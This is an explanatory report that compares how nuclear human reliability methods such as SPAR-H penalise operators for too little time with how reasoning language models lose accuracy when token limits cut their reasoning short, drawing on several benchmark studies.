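# Language models cut off mid-reasoning, compared with human operators short of time

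## What does it mean for an operator, or a model, to run short of time?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at specified tasks, for use in a quantitative risk model. Much of it developed around nuclear power plants, where analysts need to know, among other things, whether operators will have enough time. A reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, can also have too little room, because a limit on the length of its output may end the working early.

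In one accident scenario, a tube has ruptured in a steam generator, and the control room crew has opened a relief valve to lower the pressure in the reactor's coolant system. When they try to close the valve, it sticks partly open and coolant keeps escaping. Closing a second valve in the same line, the block valve, would stop the loss. The analysts who wrote the scenario allow five minutes for someone to notice the problem, work out what it is and order the block valve closed. If this takes seven minutes, the crew has failed, even if its thinking was sound at minute five. Researchers have watched real crews respond to accidents of this kind in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, as part of an international study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) helped support.

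The other, much smaller case comes from OpenAI's developer guide to its reasoning models. A sample program prompts a model for a short script that transposes a matrix, and limits the output to 300 tokens. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one.) The model's reasoning counts towards the limit. If the model is still reasoning at token 300, generation stops, the response comes back with the status "incomplete", and the customer may pay for the tokens without receiving any visible answer. In that case, the sample program prints "Ran out of tokens during reasoning".

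A developer reports the same failure in a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*. A chat application showed no text after a prompt that called for complex reasoning. The stalled responses had always used exactly 2,048 output tokens, many of them on reasoning.

### How analysts describe a shortage of time

The basic quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails at one specified task in given conditions. The task has to be specific, such as ordering the block valve closed within five minutes, because a failure described only as "makes a mistake" cannot have a probability.

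A performance-shaping factor is a condition, such as time, stress or training, that raises or lowers the error probability. SPAR-H, the US nuclear regulator's simplified HRA method, starts from a base error rate and multiplies it by eight such factors:

HEP = base error rate × available time × stress × complexity × training × procedures × ergonomics × fitness for duty × work processes

A multiplier of one leaves the rate unchanged. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) tell analysts in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* to treat a factor as nominal unless they have enough information to judge it and good reason to think it drives performance in the case at hand.

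SPAR-H divides most tasks into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis is all the mental work, from interpreting confusing readings to simply deciding to act. Action is the physical execution, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. When both must fit into one period, the analyst first sets aside the time needed for action and gives the rest to diagnosis. A shortage therefore mainly reduces the time for thinking, which is one reason to try comparing operators with reasoning models.

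The available-time factor has a slightly misleading name, as Whaley and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on the time available compared with the time the task requires, so twenty minutes may be ample for one task and hopeless for another. The difference between the two is the time margin. Suppose that a task requires 40 minutes:

- With 30 minutes the margin is negative, and time is inadequate.
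- With exactly 40 the margin is zero, and time is barely adequate.
- With 45 there is a small margin. This is the nominal level, the one to which the base error rate applies.
- With 60 the crew has extra time.
- With 100 the margin is larger than the time required, and SPAR-H calls the time expansive.

SPAR-H multiplies the chance of error by ten when time is barely adequate and treats failure as certain when time is inadequate.

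The analyst estimates the time required based on how the average operator would perform, since people differ a good deal in speed. For diagnosis, it includes observing the indicators, gathering information, discussing it and obtaining any permissions. Whaley and colleagues caution against overly precise figures because nobody can draw a hard line between the levels, especially between nominal, extra and expansive time.

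The factor also excludes a crew's feeling of being rushed, which belongs under stress. A complicated fault takes longer to diagnose, so an analyst could easily penalise the crew twice for it, once for the complexity and once for the lost time. To avoid this, the analyst marks down available time if the main difficulty is that the crew has five minutes in which to act, and complexity if it is a combination of malfunctions and faulty indications. The analyst marks down both only where each is a separate cause of trouble.

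### How a reasoning model spends tokens

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token requires one forward step, or pass of computation through the network. The reasoning chain is the text a model generates to work on a problem before answering. Many openly available models mark the start and end of the chain so that a program can separate it from the answer. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning chains, but the tokens still take up space and the customer still pays for them.

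If nothing interrupts it, a model eventually stops reasoning and answers. The number of tokens it would generate on a question q without being cut off is the natural chain length, which *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes as L(q). OpenAI says its own models use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and suggests that developers new to them reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

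Some models also have a no-thinking mode, in which they answer without first writing a separate reasoning chain. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, produce it by inserting an empty reasoning segment, so that the model starts with the answer, though it may still set out a few steps there. Not all models allow this; GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects requests that set its reasoning effort to "none".

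A token budget is the number of tokens that a model may use, either for reasoning alone or for reasoning and answer together. Under a shared budget of 1,000 tokens, a program that takes 300 tokens to write leaves 700 for working out how to write it. Nie and colleagues call a shared budget coupled and write it as |Z| + |A| ≤ b, where Z is the reasoning, A the answer and b the budget. The SPAR-H analyst reserves time for the action and leaves the rest for diagnosis, whereas under a coupled budget the reasoning comes first and the answer has to fit into what remains.

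A budget in this sense is a limit that the software enforces. An effort setting such as "low" or "high" only guides how much the model reasons, and a request in the prompt to be brief is weaker still. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises developers not to assume that a model will keep precisely to a budget requested in the prompt.

### The proposed correspondence

The two vocabularies line up as follows.

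| Control room | Reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Time required | Natural chain length (plus the answer, if both share one budget) |
| Time available | Token budget |
| Time margin | Unused tokens |
| Time available ÷ time required | Budget ratio |

Suppose a model with no token limit would write 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer. A shared budget of 4,800 tokens gives a budget ratio of 1.5 and leaves 1,600 tokens unused. A budget of 3,200 tokens gives a ratio of 1, which corresponds to barely adequate time. At 1,600 tokens the ratio is 0.5, and the budget is inadequate by the logic of SPAR-H.

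Tokens measure work done rather than elapsed time. How long a model takes to generate 3,000 tokens depends on its architecture, the hardware, and how the service batches and schedules requests. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts generated tokens because that measure depends less on the implementation. Faster hardware does not let a model generate more tokens under the same budget. For a human crew, minutes pass whether or not anyone is making progress, and a quicker operator can think more in each minute. The comparison therefore depends on the ratio between what the task takes and what the limit allows, and it would fail if someone converted tokens into seconds.

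Natural chain length is also an imperfect measure of time required. The SPAR-H analyst estimates what a task needs, but natural chain length is what a model uses when nobody stops it, which may be more than it needs. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models often use more than they need. If half of a 3,000-token chain were redundant, a reasoning budget of 1,500 tokens would be just enough, even though the table would class it as inadequate. A chain that falls into a repeating loop is a worse problem, because it may have no natural end to measure.

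Another practical difficulty is that nobody knows the natural length of a chain until the model has finished it. Experimenters can give every question the same number of tokens, but then the budget ratio differs from question to question and the short chains finish uncut. Or they can let each chain finish and then cut it at, say, 30% of its length. That fraction is much closer to a budget ratio, but no one could set such a limit in advance on a live system. Wang and colleagues use both designs and warn readers not to treat them as interchangeable.

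### Three ways to cut reasoning short

A hard cap is a limit at which generation ends, whether or not the model has given an answer. If the model is still reasoning at that point, there is no answer to mark. Twist and colleagues call this failure reasoning-trace overflow.

A forced answer is one the model gives after an experimenter stops its reasoning at a set point, for instance after 1,500 tokens, and makes it answer from the unfinished text.

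An early exit also ends the chain of reasoning before the model would finish on its own, but the timing depends on a rule for when the model has done enough to answer. The rule may be based on a measure of the model's confidence, or on whether its provisional answers have stopped changing.

A model stopped by a hard cap most resembles a crew that is still diagnosing when its five minutes run out. The crew has given no order, so the analyst records a failure, however close the crew had come. Twist and colleagues are equally strict. They count an overflow when a model uses its whole output budget on reasoning and returns an answer of length zero, and they do not search the unfinished reasoning for usable code. Nie and colleagues, working mostly on mathematics, do search the truncated text for a number that might be the answer, which they acknowledge favours the reasoning mode. How often a model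 "fails" under a hard cap therefore depends partly on how its output is marked.

Forcing a model to answer is more like a shift supervisor telling an operator at minute five to decide now. The operator's decision may still be right. SPAR-H has no level for this, because it treats failure as certain once the time available is less than the time required. A model made to answer partway through its reasoning can also be right, either because it had already reached the answer or because it guessed correctly on a multiple-choice question.

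An early exit is like a supervisor hearing the diagnosis, judging it good enough and ordering the action with minutes to spare. In the general procedure Nguyen and colleagues describe, a verifier scores the reasoning so far at certain checkpoints, and if the score meets the stopping rule's condition, the software adds the marker that closes the chain. When an exit goes wrong because the model had not yet worked out enough, the fault lies in the judgement, not the size of the budget. An early exit is therefore the loosest match for a shortage of time, though it does show how much of a chain a model can do without.

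A model may keep deriving and checking in its answer after its reasoning chain has been closed, which Nguyen and colleagues call post-stop reasoning leakage. When this happens, a budget that covers only the chain understates the work that went into the answer, so it helps to count reasoning and answer tokens separately, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends.

### The question to test

With the table, we can use the human multipliers to predict how often a model will fail under a limit. The failure ratio is the failure rate under a limit divided by the failure rate with ample budget. If a model gets 4% of problems wrong with ample budget, a multiplier of ten implies that it will get 40% wrong at a budget ratio of 1. Below that ratio, it should get nothing right.

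Models often start from a much higher failure rate than trained operators do, and a model that fails on 30% of problems cannot fail ten times as often. In such cases the comparison has to use an odds ratio, because odds can be multiplied by ten without implying a probability above one. A 30% failure rate means odds of 3 to 7, and ten times those odds is 30 to 7, or a failure rate of about 81%.

The remaining question is whether, under each of the three kinds of limit, the probability of failure rises as steeply as the HRA multipliers imply when the budget ratio shrinks.

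## How large are the human penalties for too little time, and what are they based on?

SPAR-H has a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, which applies when every performance-shaping factor is nominal. The available-time factor raises or lowers these rates. The 2005 SPAR-H manual defines the factor's levels separately for diagnosis and action.

| Level | Time available for diagnosis | Time available for action | Multiplier |
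|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Too little, whatever the operators do | Less than the time required | None (failure is certain) |
| Barely adequate | Two thirds of the average time required | About equal to the time required | 10 |
| Nominal | Enough, on average | A little more than the time required | 1 |
| Extra | Up to twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 5 times the time required | 0.1 |
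| Expansive | More than twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 50 times the time required | 0.01 |

A crew diagnosing a fault has an error probability of 0.01 with nominal time and 0.1, ten times as high, with barely adequate time. With inadequate time, the analyst assigns a probability of 1 instead of applying a multiplier. That is 100 times the base rate for a diagnosis and 1,000 times the base rate for an action.

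Most tasks involve both diagnosis and action, and the analyst calculates the probability of failure for each before combining them. If time is barely adequate for the diagnosis but nominal for the action, the total is 0.1 + 0.001 − (0.1 × 0.001), or about 0.101, nearly all of it from the diagnosis. Subtracting the product avoids double-counting cases in which a crew fails at both.

The tenfold penalty is relative to nominal time, which includes only a small margin. A crew with expansive time has a diagnosis error probability of 0.0001, and the probability is a thousand times higher when time is barely adequate. This matters for comparisons with language models because experimenters often measure a model's baseline with far more tokens than it needs.

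Analysts can give only limited credit for extra time. An action with expansive time gets an error probability of 0.00001, which is also the lowest value Whaley and colleagues suggest for any single task. Below that, they argue, events that analysts normally ignore start to matter, such as an operator having a heart attack. They also point to the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators had many hours and still made mistakes.

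### Two definitions of "barely adequate"

The 2005 manual and the 2011 guidance use the same multiplier for what look like different amounts of time. The manual sets barely adequate time for diagnosis at two thirds of the average time required, while the guidance sets it at a time margin of zero.

Suppose the average crew needs 40 minutes to diagnose a fault. Time is barely adequate at about 27 minutes under the manual's definition, but at 40 minutes under the guidance if the analyst treats the average as the time required. For a crew with 30 minutes, an analyst using the manual would probably choose barely adequate and enter a failure probability of 0.1. Under that reading of the guidance, the same crew would have a negative margin and failure would be certain.

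The conflict largely disappears if "time required" means the least time in which a good crew could do the job. Failure is then certain only when even a fast crew could not finish. Whaley and colleagues allow for this reading. They suggest judging nominal time either by the average operator or by estimating the minimum time a better-than-average operator needs and adding a little extra. If that minimum is 27 minutes, the time margin is zero when 27 minutes are available, and the two definitions agree.

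The choice of definition affects how we apply the human multipliers to a model. A model's natural chain length is closer to an average than to a minimum, so under the manual's definition the tenfold penalty would apply at a budget ratio of about 0.67 instead of 1, and certain failure would begin somewhere below that. Only the stricter reading implies that a model should get nothing right below a ratio of 1.

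### Where the factor of ten comes from

For years the documents on SPAR-H did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) tried to explain this in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Blackman had co-written the first version of the method in 1995, so the paper is partly his reconstruction of his own team's decisions.

The main source was the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an older and much more laborious method whose handbook the NRC published in 1983. One of its tables gives the probability that control room staff will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a certain time. Boring and Blackman match its entries to the SPAR-H levels:

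| Time to diagnose the event | THERP error probability | SPAR-H level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | Inadequate |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | Barely adequate |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | Nominal |
| 1 hour | 0.001 | Extra |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | Expansive |

The factor of ten is the ratio between the table's entries for 20 and 30 minutes. The manual's definition of barely adequate time probably comes from the same entries, since 20 minutes is two thirds of 30. The error probability falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Going from 20 to 30 minutes reduces it from 0.1 to 0.01, the next tenfold reduction takes another 30 minutes, and the one after that takes 23 hours.

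Thirty minutes became the nominal case because of a general industry rule about how long operators should have before they must act. The base rate for action comes from a 1975 US reactor safety study, which put the chance of operating a switch in error at 0.001, assuming the decision was right. THERP has similar figures for simple slips, such as misreading a digital indicator or following a written step incorrectly.

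SPAR-H converted THERP's minutes into proportions of the time a task requires. Where THERP gives an error probability at 20 minutes, SPAR-H gives one at two thirds of the required time. A crew with 200 seconds for a five-minute diagnosis therefore gets the same penalty as a crew with 20 minutes for a 30-minute one. This may be reasonable, but the THERP table cannot show that it is, because the table has only one time scale. That weakens the comparison with models, which depends entirely on proportions.

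The mapping also skips an entry in the THERP table between one minute and 20 minutes. SPAR-H has no level for this range, in which a crew is badly short of time but might still succeed.

The evidence for action is thinner. Boring and Blackman give THERP counterparts for the time levels only under diagnosis, though the multipliers for action are the same. The 2005 manual does compare its action multipliers with those of other methods. For a shortage of time it lists:

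- 11 in HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique
- 5 in CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method
- 10 in ASEP, the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program procedure
- 10 in THERP.

The penalties of ten in THERP, ASEP and SPAR-H are not independent estimates, because ASEP is a simplified version of THERP and SPAR-H grew out of both. HEART and CREAM are a better check because they come from a separate European line of work. They suggest a penalty between five and eleven, although each method defines a shortage of time differently.

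### How much of this is judgement?

The first version of SPAR-H, from 1995, had no "barely adequate" level for time. It combined time with complexity, stress and workload in a single factor, and an analyst could choose only inadequate, adequate or expansive time. Under low stress, adequate and expansive time both had a multiplier of 1. Under high stress, the multiplier was 5 for adequate time and 2 for expansive time, so the extra time helped only when stress was high.

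The 1999 revision split this factor into available time, stress and complexity, and added the barely adequate level with its multiplier of ten. It also introduced credit for extra time.

The developers used expert judgement to decide which THERP task best matched each SPAR-H level, and to fill the gaps where nothing matched. Boring and Blackman say that the credits for good conditions (multipliers below one) came from judgement, with no direct link to THERP or to empirical data. This seems inconsistent with their mapping, which lists THERP entries for extra and expansive time. Either way, the tenfold penalty has a clearer basis than most of the credits.

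A clear basis in THERP is not a test on operators. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not really multiply and may not be independent. They leave it to future empirical work to establish how well the numbers reflect human performance, and they say the method "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates". It seems fair to read the factor of ten as an order of magnitude. A measured penalty of six or fifteen would not contradict it, but 1.5 or 100 would.

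### Keeping time apart from stress and complexity

Stress, which includes a crew's feeling of being rushed, has a multiplier of 2 when high and 5 when extreme. Whaley and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard for both. Some anxiety in a situation the crew has trained for still counts as nominal, and a little stress can help people concentrate. Stress is extreme when most people's performance deteriorates drastically, for example because they feel physically threatened.

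Complexity has the same two multipliers, 2 for a moderately complex task and 5 for a highly complex one.

**Example – one cause counted three times**

A crew has barely adequate time to diagnose a fairly simple fault. Counting time alone, the analyst gets 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

A second analyst reasons that the deadline will put the crew under high stress, and that the fault is highly complex because there is so little time to deal with it. This raises the estimated chance of failure from one in ten to certainty (0.01 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 1), although the second analyst has found no new problem.

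Under the rule against double counting, analysts who have already penalised a lack of time should keep its effect on the stress rating to a minimum. They may still rate two factors in opposite directions, for example when a crew has a complex fault but plenty of time to deal with it.

A similar question arises with models, because a model usually reasons for longer on a hard problem when it isn't cut off. If easy and hard problems get the same number of tokens, the model will fail more often on the hard ones, partly because they are hard and partly because the budget covers less of the reasoning they need. Only the failures due to the second cause should be attributed to the available-time factor.

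### The formula that keeps the result below one

A crew sometimes faces several separate problems at once, such as barely adequate time, high stress from a threat to the plant, and a highly complex set of malfunctions. The combined multiplier is again 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, but here the analyst has good reason to apply all three factors. Simple multiplication would make failure certain, although no single factor would do so alone.

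The SPAR-H worksheets contain an adjustment for cases with three or more negative factors. If N is the base error rate and C is the product of all the multipliers, then:

HEP = (N × C) ÷ (N × (C − 1) + 1)

For this crew, N is 0.01 and C is 100, so the numerator is 1, the denominator is 1.99, and the error probability is about 0.50.

The formula multiplies the odds of failure by C. To see this, subtract the HEP from one to get the probability of success:

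1 − HEP = (1 − N) ÷ (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the bottom line and leaves:

HEP ÷ (1 − HEP) = C × N ÷ (1 − N)

The left side is the odds of failure after the adjustment, and N ÷ (1 − N) is the odds at the base rate. In the example, the base odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 100 gives odds of 100 to 99, or a probability of about 0.50. The probability stays below one however large C becomes.

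Whaley and colleagues describe the formula as the remedy whenever the result might exceed one, so counting negative factors is not quite the right test for when to use it. A crew with barely adequate time and no procedures has only two negative factors, but their multipliers are 10 and 50. The simple product is 0.01 × 10 × 50 = 5, which is impossible as a probability, while the formula gives about 0.83.

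At low error rates, the two calculations give similar results. With a base rate of 0.01 and a single multiplier of ten, multiplication gives 0.1 and the formula gives 0.092. The difference is large at the failure rates common among language models, so the comparison with models needs odds ratios. SPAR-H is a precedent for using them, but it isn't evidence that a shortage of time multiplies the odds of failure by a constant, because its developers used the formula to keep probabilities below one.

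### Later treatments of time

Newer methods deal with time differently, and one of them drops the tenfold penalty. HUNTER is a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for simulating operators' work as an accident unfolds. The simulated plant determines how much time is left, and the software compares this with the time each task takes. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool*, give the rules for its automatic time factor. For an action, the multiplier is:

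- 0.01 if the time available is at least 50 times the time the task takes
- 0.1 if it is at least 5 times but less than 50
- 1 if it is at least equal but less than 5 times.

If there is less time than the task takes, the task fails. Diagnosis has different thresholds, but it also has a multiplier of 1 until the time runs out and then fails. There is no "barely adequate" level. Analysts who prefer the standard SPAR-H multipliers can still select them.

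The rules produce odd jumps in the multiplier. Park and colleagues work through a 50-second task that the crew must finish within 3,000 seconds. With 1,900 seconds left, the multiplier for diagnosis is 0.01. With 1,800 seconds left it is 1, because the crew no longer has more than 30 minutes, even though it still has 36 times as long as it needs. The multiplier then stays at 1 until the last 100 seconds, and the task fails when no time is left. Whaley and colleagues had warned analysts about such threshold effects and about taking the 30-minute criterion too literally.

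Park and colleagues present these rules as a way to automate the calculation and do not report testing them against operators, so the absence of a tenfold penalty is not evidence that the penalty was wrong. Leaving it out does make sense in a simulation, which can track whether the crew finishes in time. A static method needs some other way to express the risk that a crew with almost no margin will run over.

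HUNTER also lets stress carry over from one task to the next. Drawing on studies of stress hormones, Park and colleagues assume that the effect takes up to 60 minutes to build and 180 minutes to fade. In their example, a task with a stress multiplier of 2 lasts 200 seconds, so the multiplier reaches 1.65 before the task ends. The stress still affects the crew during the next task and combines with any new stress. If a short deadline causes stress, some of the harm may therefore appear after the deadline has passed.

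NRC staff have also developed a newer method, described in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022). It has a separate term for the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, so it treats running out of time as a different kind of failure from making a mistake with enough time.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that crews take 40 minutes on average to diagnose a fault, and that their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If they have 40 minutes, half of them will run out of time. If they have two thirds of the average, about 27 minutes, roughly nine in ten will. They would need about 53 minutes for only one in ten to run out.

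SPAR-H, by contrast, assigns an error probability of 0.1 when a crew has two thirds of the average time. The two can agree only if crews speed up considerably under pressure or if analysts overestimate the time required. Both are plausible, since people can skip optional checks and discussion. The SPAR-H figure therefore already includes some ability to adapt, whereas a model without information about its limit has no basis for shortening its work.

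Neither SPAR-H nor the made-up example covers the quality of an early answer. Psychologists study this with response deadlines, where people must answer at a set moment whether or not they feel ready. Accuracy usually falls gradually towards chance as the deadline gets shorter. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to a forced answer, while the SPAR-H multipliers apply to a crew that has to complete a correct diagnosis before time runs out.

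## What happens when the output limit is reached before the model has answered?

When a model's reasoning and answer share a hard cap of 512 tokens, there are four possible outcomes:

- The chain ends at token 400. The model has 112 tokens left for its answer, which is plenty for a number.
- The chain ends at token 505. The model starts its answer and may run out partway through.
- The chain needs 540 tokens. Generation stops at 512, and the answer never begins.
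- The chain falls into a loop. No cap would be large enough.

Unless the prompt mentions the cap, the model's first 512 tokens are essentially the ones it would have written under a cap of 5,000.

### How the losses add up

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Limited to 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together, the model got 56.9% right. To explain this score, they divided the responses into those that finished and those that hit the limit.

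A correct response belongs to one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up:

P(correct) = P(finished and correct) + P(unfinished and correct)

Each term on the right is the size of a group multiplied by the accuracy within it. If F is the share of chains that finish, c their accuracy and t the accuracy of the unfinished ones, then:

accuracy = F × c + (1 − F) × t

With a 512-token limit, the model finished its reasoning on 37.4% of the problems (about 493), and 99.0% of those answers were correct. It reached the limit on the other 826, but 31.8% of those were still marked correct. The total was 488 + 263 = 751 correct answers out of 1,319, or 56.9%.

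| | 256-token cap | 512-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cap ÷ median chain length (540 tokens) | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Chains that finish | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy of finished chains | 100% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of unfinished chains | 16.8% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy with reasoning | 18.0% | 56.9% |
| Overall accuracy in no-thinking mode | 87.5% | 93.1% |

With a cap of 2,048 tokens, nearly four times the median chain length, about 93% of chains finish. Nie and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 93.1% at this cap, but they give less detail about it than about the smaller caps.

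The unfinished share, 1 − F, corresponds to IDHEAS-ECA's separate term for running out of time. Qwen3-8B made very few mistakes on the chains it finished, so nearly all its failures at 512 tokens were unfinished chains. Its 99.0% accuracy on finished chains overstates its ability, however, because chains for easier problems tend to be shorter and so are more likely to finish.

The formula is true by arithmetic once all its parts are measured, so its agreement with the observed 56.9% doesn't test it. A better test is whether values measured at one token limit predict accuracy at another. On five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, values measured at 512 tokens predicted accuracy at 2,048 to within 0.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the prediction from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens was off by about 12 points. Between those two limits, the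 accuracy of unfinished chains rose from 17.8% to 36.5%, as more of them got far enough to contain the answer.

### When answering directly does better

In no-thinking mode, the same model used only 152 tokens on average under the 512-token cap, and 99.7% of its responses ended on their own. The cap was ample for this mode but much too small for thinking mode on the same problems, so the time required depends on the method as well as the task. A tighter cap did hurt no-thinking mode, whose accuracy was 50.8% at 128 tokens.

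As the cap rises, reasoning catches up. Nie and colleagues call the point where the two modes are equally accurate the crossover budget. If N is the accuracy of no-thinking mode, then at the crossover:

N = F × c + (1 − F) × t

Solving for F gives the share of chains that must finish:

F = (N − t) ÷ (c − t)

If we count every unfinished chain as wrong, we can roughly estimate the share of chains that must finish for reasoning to match the accuracy of answering without it. This share is the accuracy without reasoning divided by the accuracy of finished chains. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it is 0.931 ÷ 0.990, or about 94%. The share that finishes comes close to this at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where the two modes are about equally accurate, but reasoning uses 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 without it.

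Reasoning can help more on harder problems. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the model scored 16.6% with reasoning and 49.9% without it when limited to 256 tokens. The score with reasoning was still slightly lower at 1,024 tokens but was higher at 2,048, by 86.0% to 75.1%. The gap changed most on a task of tracking three objects as people swap them. At 256 tokens the model got 0.8% right with reasoning and 88.8% without it, and at 2,048 tokens it got 99.2% and 94.8%.

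On MATH-500 the crossover came later still. Reasoning trailed 54.8% to 68.4% at 2,048 tokens and led 71.0% to 68.6% at 4,096. Another run on different hardware with a different random seed gave 44.0% for reasoning at 2,048 tokens, so the scores are noisy and a lead of two or three points at the crossover is weak evidence.

That lower-scoring run also shows how unevenly one cap affects easy and hard problems. At 2,048 tokens, the model solved 81.4% of the problems at the easiest level of MATH-500 and 21.6% at the hardest. Nie and colleagues do not report the accuracy at each level without a cap, so the effect of difficulty cannot be separated from that of the cap.

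### Do larger models lose more?

Nie and colleagues report that the penalty grows with model size. At 512 tokens, the gap between direct answers and reasoning on GSM8K was 36.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 77.1 points for one with 27 billion parameters. However, the two models come from different generations of the Qwen family. Their results for all four models suggest another explanation:

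| Model | No-thinking mode | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% | 36.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B (120 problems) | 98.3% | 60.0% | 38.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% | 77.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% | 77.1 points |

Within each generation, a model three or four times as large has almost the same gap. The gap jumps between generations, from Qwen3-8B to the barely larger Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model writes much longer reasoning chains, with a median of 993 tokens against 540. The test of the 32-billion-parameter model was small, but its result suggests that size alone doesn't explain the gap.

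The results from the four models do support a simpler rule, that models with longer chains lose more under the same cap. Only 0.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's chains finished within 512 tokens. Even with 4,096 tokens, 53 of its 200 chains on a sample of GSM8K were unfinished, and it scored 87.5% with reasoning, compared with 98.0% without. Of the 147 chains that finished, 144 gave the right answer, so the model was able to solve the problems.

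### Giving the answer its own allowance

If reasoning can use up the space for the answer, an obvious repair is to set some space aside. Nie and colleagues call this split-budget generation, and their simplest version, IRIS, has three steps:

1. The model tries the problem in no-thinking mode with a small budget. If the response ends on its own, the software accepts it.
2. Otherwise, the model reasons up to a second limit. If the chain finishes, its answer stands.
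3. If the chain does not finish, the software gives the problem and the unfinished chain to the model in no-thinking mode, with a separate budget for the answer.

For comparison they use a procedure with the first two steps only. The difference between the two is what the separate answer recovers:

| Test on MATH-500 | Reasoning limit | Without separate answer | With separate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
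| Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | 55.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (200 problems, average of three runs) | 4,096 | 45.0% | 79.5% |

The smaller model gains less at 4,096 tokens because fewer of its chains are unfinished. On 106 problems that it had not completed in the first step, every chain then hit a 1,024-token limit, and the separate answer raised accuracy from 10.4% to 35.8%.

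The repair recovers much of the loss caused by the cap, but reasoning still does not always help. With the repair and a reasoning limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scores 67.2%, slightly below the 68.4% it gets without reasoning. At 4,096 tokens, it scores 74.0% with reasoning and 68.6% without.

The reason the repair works is less clear. Nie and colleagues argue that the shortage of tokens is the smaller part of the problem, because a model in thinking mode tends to keep reasoning when it gets more tokens, whereas no-thinking mode produces an answer. On 64 unfinished chains from MATH-500, searching the reasoning text yielded the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a no-thinking pass over the same text. They acknowledge that the second pass also changes the prompt and the context, so the mode may not account for all of the improvement.

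They also tried reserving half of a 512-token budget for the answer without changing mode. Accuracy on GSM8K was 56.0%, the same as without the reserve. The average length (460 tokens) and the share of responses that hit the limit (62.6%) were also identical. If the reserve had stopped the reasoning at 256 tokens, at least one of these figures should have changed. The reserve may therefore not have taken effect, in which case the result doesn't support their argument as strongly as it appears to.

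### Does unfinished reasoning mislead a model?

An unfinished chain of reasoning wastes tokens, and *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it can also leave the model in a muddled state from which it produces wrong answers.

They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Prompts told each model to reason in code, in comments, in both, in any way it liked, or not at all. For each combination of model, benchmark and style, they recorded how many tokens the model used without a limit, and then capped it at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. In several cases, capped reasoning scored far below no reasoning:

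| Model | Cap, as a share of usual tokens | Free reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 7% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 17% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 17% | 67% |

Grok was the exception. It scored 83% with free reasoning at a tenth of its usual tokens, and 97% at 70%.

Su and colleagues do not state how many problems they used in the capped tests. Their appendix says the problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions a year across two papers, and the percentages all fit a total of 30. If that is the total, DeepSeek's 53% and 17% are 16 and 5 correct answers. The 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 36–70% and 7–34%, so the gap is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The evidence is weaker for their claim that mixing code and comments is worse than using either alone. One of their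 examples, Grok's 80% against 90%, would be a difference of three problems.

Equal percentages did not mean equal numbers of tokens, because each style had its own baseline. Half the usual tokens might be several thousand for free reasoning and a few dozen for a direct answer. Direct answers therefore probably did better with far fewer tokens, which makes the result more useful to someone trying to save money. Unlike the tests on Qwen3-8B, the table does not compare two uses of the same token budget.

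The scores under the 10% cap raise a further doubt. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits. If Gemini normally gave only that number when told not to reason, a tenth of that output would be less than one token. Yet it scored 67% under the cap. Either its usual "no reasoning" response contained much more than the answer, perhaps including some working, or the cap did not operate as described. Grok scored 83% under the cap. Unless a few very long reasoning chains inflated its baseline, it must have reasoned outside the cap or not needed most of its usual reasoning.

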